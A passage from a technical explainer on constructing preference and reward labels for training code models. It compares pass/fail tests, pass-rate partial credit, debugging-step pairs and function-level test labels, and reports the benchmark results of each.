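| Correctness | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| Speed | 64.6% | 83.7% |
| Memory use | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| Readability and maintainability | 75.1% | 86.1% |
| Security | 75.0% | 93.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. The general-purpose model was good at judging correctness but much weaker on the other criteria, so a model trained on its labels would learn little about speed. The comparison somewhat favours Themis, because part of the benchmark comes from the same kind of GitHub changes as its training data, though from different projects.

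Paul and colleagues also tested whether the criteria interfere with each other. Models trained on pairs for a single criterion did worse than the full model, even on that criterion. This could be because pairs for one criterion also help the model learn the others, or because the full model was trained on more pairs.

Naming the relevant criterion also helped. The full model was right 89.8% of the time when its prompt named the criterion at stake and 88.2% when the prompt listed all five. Compared with a model trained without criteria in its prompts, which scored 87.9%, naming the relevant criterion added nearly two points and listing all five added only 0.3. Someone labelling DPO pairs for a particular quality should ask about that quality alone.

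Reward models that wrote out a score as text often did badly because their scales were too coarse. One 14-billion-parameter model that applies rubrics averaged 45%, which is below chance, probably because ties counted as errors. CriterAlign found a similar problem in its comparison with separate yes/no scores. Most reward models were also poor at recognising degrees of partial correctness, which tests can measure directly.

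### Pass/fail pairs and partial credit

To build pairs from tests, a developer has the model write several programs for each problem and runs them all. A program that passes every test becomes the chosen response, and one that fails becomes the rejected response. This works only if the attempts include both kinds. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

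$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

The chance is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 34% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95, and 8% when $p$ is 0.01. The hardest problems therefore yield very few pairs, although a model may have the most to learn from them.

If no attempt passes every test, pass rates could still provide a preference pair, with a program that passes eight of ten tests chosen over one that passes two. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether such partial credit helps in reinforcement learning, but did not test DPO. One set of models received a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, while the other received the share of tests passed. The training algorithms were GRPO and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the rest but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

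| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary reward | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary reward | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO, but the advantage disappeared as training continued. Final pass@1 differed by at most 0.3 points in three of the four comparisons and was 2.2 points lower with partial credit in the other. Pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did using pass rates as the reward at first and switching to the binary reward a third of the way through.

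A shortage of information doesn't explain this, since nearly half of the rewards in the useful groups of attempts lay strictly between 0 and 1. The pass rate was a poor guide to how close a program was to being right. In one task, computing products over a large grid, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time, while a program with a better approach failed every test because of one logical error. That error would be easy to fix, but the brute-force program needed a different algorithm.

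Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify the attempts at 392 problems that no attempt had fully solved. For 318 of these problems, the attempts included both nearly correct programs and programs with an unsuitable approach. In 116 of the 318, an unsuitable program had the highest pass rate. In 225 of the 392, training would have reinforced at least one unsuitable program and discouraged at least one nearly correct one.

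DPO pairs built from pass rates would probably have the same errors. In the grid example, the brute-force program would be the chosen response by 84 points, and a loss that uses score gaps would give this misleading pair extra weight. A pass/fail label would produce no pair, which is better than training the model towards the wrong algorithm.

### Pairs from debugging steps

Knowing where an error is avoids this problem because it doesn't require ranking two failed programs. When a developer or a model fixes a bug, the versions before and after the fix form a pair. Most of their text is identical, so the difference between them points to the error.

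Plain DPO only partly uses this, because the text after an edit can still affect the loss, as with the edited answers described earlier. If a fix changes one comparison operator in the third line of a 40-line function, training still acts on the 37 lines below it. Target-DPO, which Wu, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its pairs from debugging records and concentrates the loss on the tokens that changed.

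### Labels for each function

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, found the errors by testing each function separately. Their method prepares the data in four steps:

1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rewrites a correct solution as several functions. The method keeps the new version only if it still passes the original tests.
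2. The same model writes tests for each function, and the method keeps those that the correct version passes.
3. The model being trained receives the outline of the program and fills in the functions, eight times per problem.
4. A computer tests each completed program as a whole. It also inserts each function into the correct program and tests it there, so that errors elsewhere can't affect the result.

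The training method builds on KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Let $s$ be the log-ratio of a program, as in the DPO loss, and let $z_0$ measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. With the default settings, the loss for a program with $n$ functions is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-v)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(1-v_i),\qquad v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta[s-z_0]\big)&\text{if it passes}\\ \sigma\big(\beta[z_0-s]\big)&\text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

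Each $v_i$ has the same form as $v$ but covers only the tokens of one function and uses that function's test result. The sum excludes functions without valid tests.

In the program with four functions and an error in the last, the first term initially pushes down the likelihood of the whole program. The second term adds a push a quarter as strong to each function, downwards for the faulty one and upwards for the other three. The faulty function therefore gets 125% of the original downward push and the correct ones get 75%. This means that the correct functions in a failed program still become less likely at first, though more slowly, even though Nechnech and colleagues describe the method as reinforcing them. The balance can change later because the first term tends to weaken sooner, as the whole program's log-ratio covers more tokens.

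They compared this method with KTO, DPO and Target-DPO. BigCodeBench tests programs that need many library functions, and LiveCodeBench uses recent competition problems.

| Model and training | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, start | 79.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 81.1% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Target-DPO | 80.5% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| KTO | 83.5% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
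| KTO with function labels | 83.5% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, start | 71.3% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| DPO | 72.6% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Target-DPO | 73.8% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| KTO | 72.6% | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| KTO with function labels | 73.2% | 12.8% | 13.1% |

Function labels gave the best result on both of the harder benchmarks, but the margins are small. The BigCodeBench Hard scores are all multiples of about 0.68 points, which implies 148 problems, so the lead over KTO is two problems for the Qwen model and one for the DeepSeek model. The Qwen result is more convincing because it was repeated over three runs, in which function labels averaged 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, compared with 11.3% for KTO, and were ahead every time. On LiveCodeBench, function labels averaged 12.3% and KTO 10.9%. The five easier benchmarks showed almost no difference.

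Only the comparison with KTO isolates the effect of the function labels, because both methods used the same programs. DPO could use only problems with both a passing and a failing attempt, and for the Qwen models KTO also trained on about 5,000 correct reference solutions. Target-DPO trained on its own 59,000 pairs, so its results are weak evidence on whether debugging steps or function tests locate errors better.

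### Where the function labels helped

A function label sometimes contradicts the result for the whole program. In one scheduling problem, a program passed every supplied test even though one of its functions left the number of tasks out of a calculation, a mistake that the function's own test caught. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored such contradictions, the Qwen model scored 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, the same as KTO. The function labels were most useful where the ordinary test result was misleading, so better tests for the whole program might provide part of the same benefit.

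The labels located real errors. Replacing the functions that had failed their tests with correct versions repaired 74.9% of failed programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed their tests repaired 1.2%.

However, function tests aren't enough on their own. In a task about matching pairs of shoes, the program was wrong, but every function passed because the only valid test for the main one used an empty list. Training on function labels without the result for the whole program lowered the Qwen model's BigCodeBench Hard score to 10.0%, about the same as before training.

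A language model was a poor substitute for running the tests. GPT-5.4 mini read each function with its tests and predicted whether it would pass. It was right about 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. Training on these labels gave a worse model, especially on the two harder benchmarks. A rubric judge that looks for faults in code may also mark working code as faulty, and its detailed explanations could make the wrong labels look trustworthy.

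### When a pass/fail result is enough

A pass/fail label is hard to improve on when the tests are thorough, the model solves a problem on some attempts but not others, and correctness is the main goal. The label then orders most pairs correctly, and the 2026 experiments suggest that adding the number of passed tests helps little or not at all. If good solutions are available, fine-tuning on them first is likely to help more than refining the labels.

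Function labels can add a point or two on hard problems, but preparing the data for the Qwen model took about 78 GPU-hours. Rewriting solutions and generating tests that other models can reuse took 67 of those hours. The method also needs programs that divide into separately testable functions. Only 44% of the eligible problems from one of its two sources made it through the rewriting step, and the hardest competition problems had dropped out before that. A developer who doubts the tests should probably improve those first.

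Quality scores become more useful as the model gets better at passing tests. If 95% of its attempts pass, all eight attempts will pass on about two thirds of problems, and pass/fail labels can't produce a preference pair. A judge can still compare these programs for readability or efficiency, and whichever one it prefers will pass the tests. Where no attempt passes, a developer can collect a correct solution from a stronger model or a person instead of giving failed attempts partial credit.
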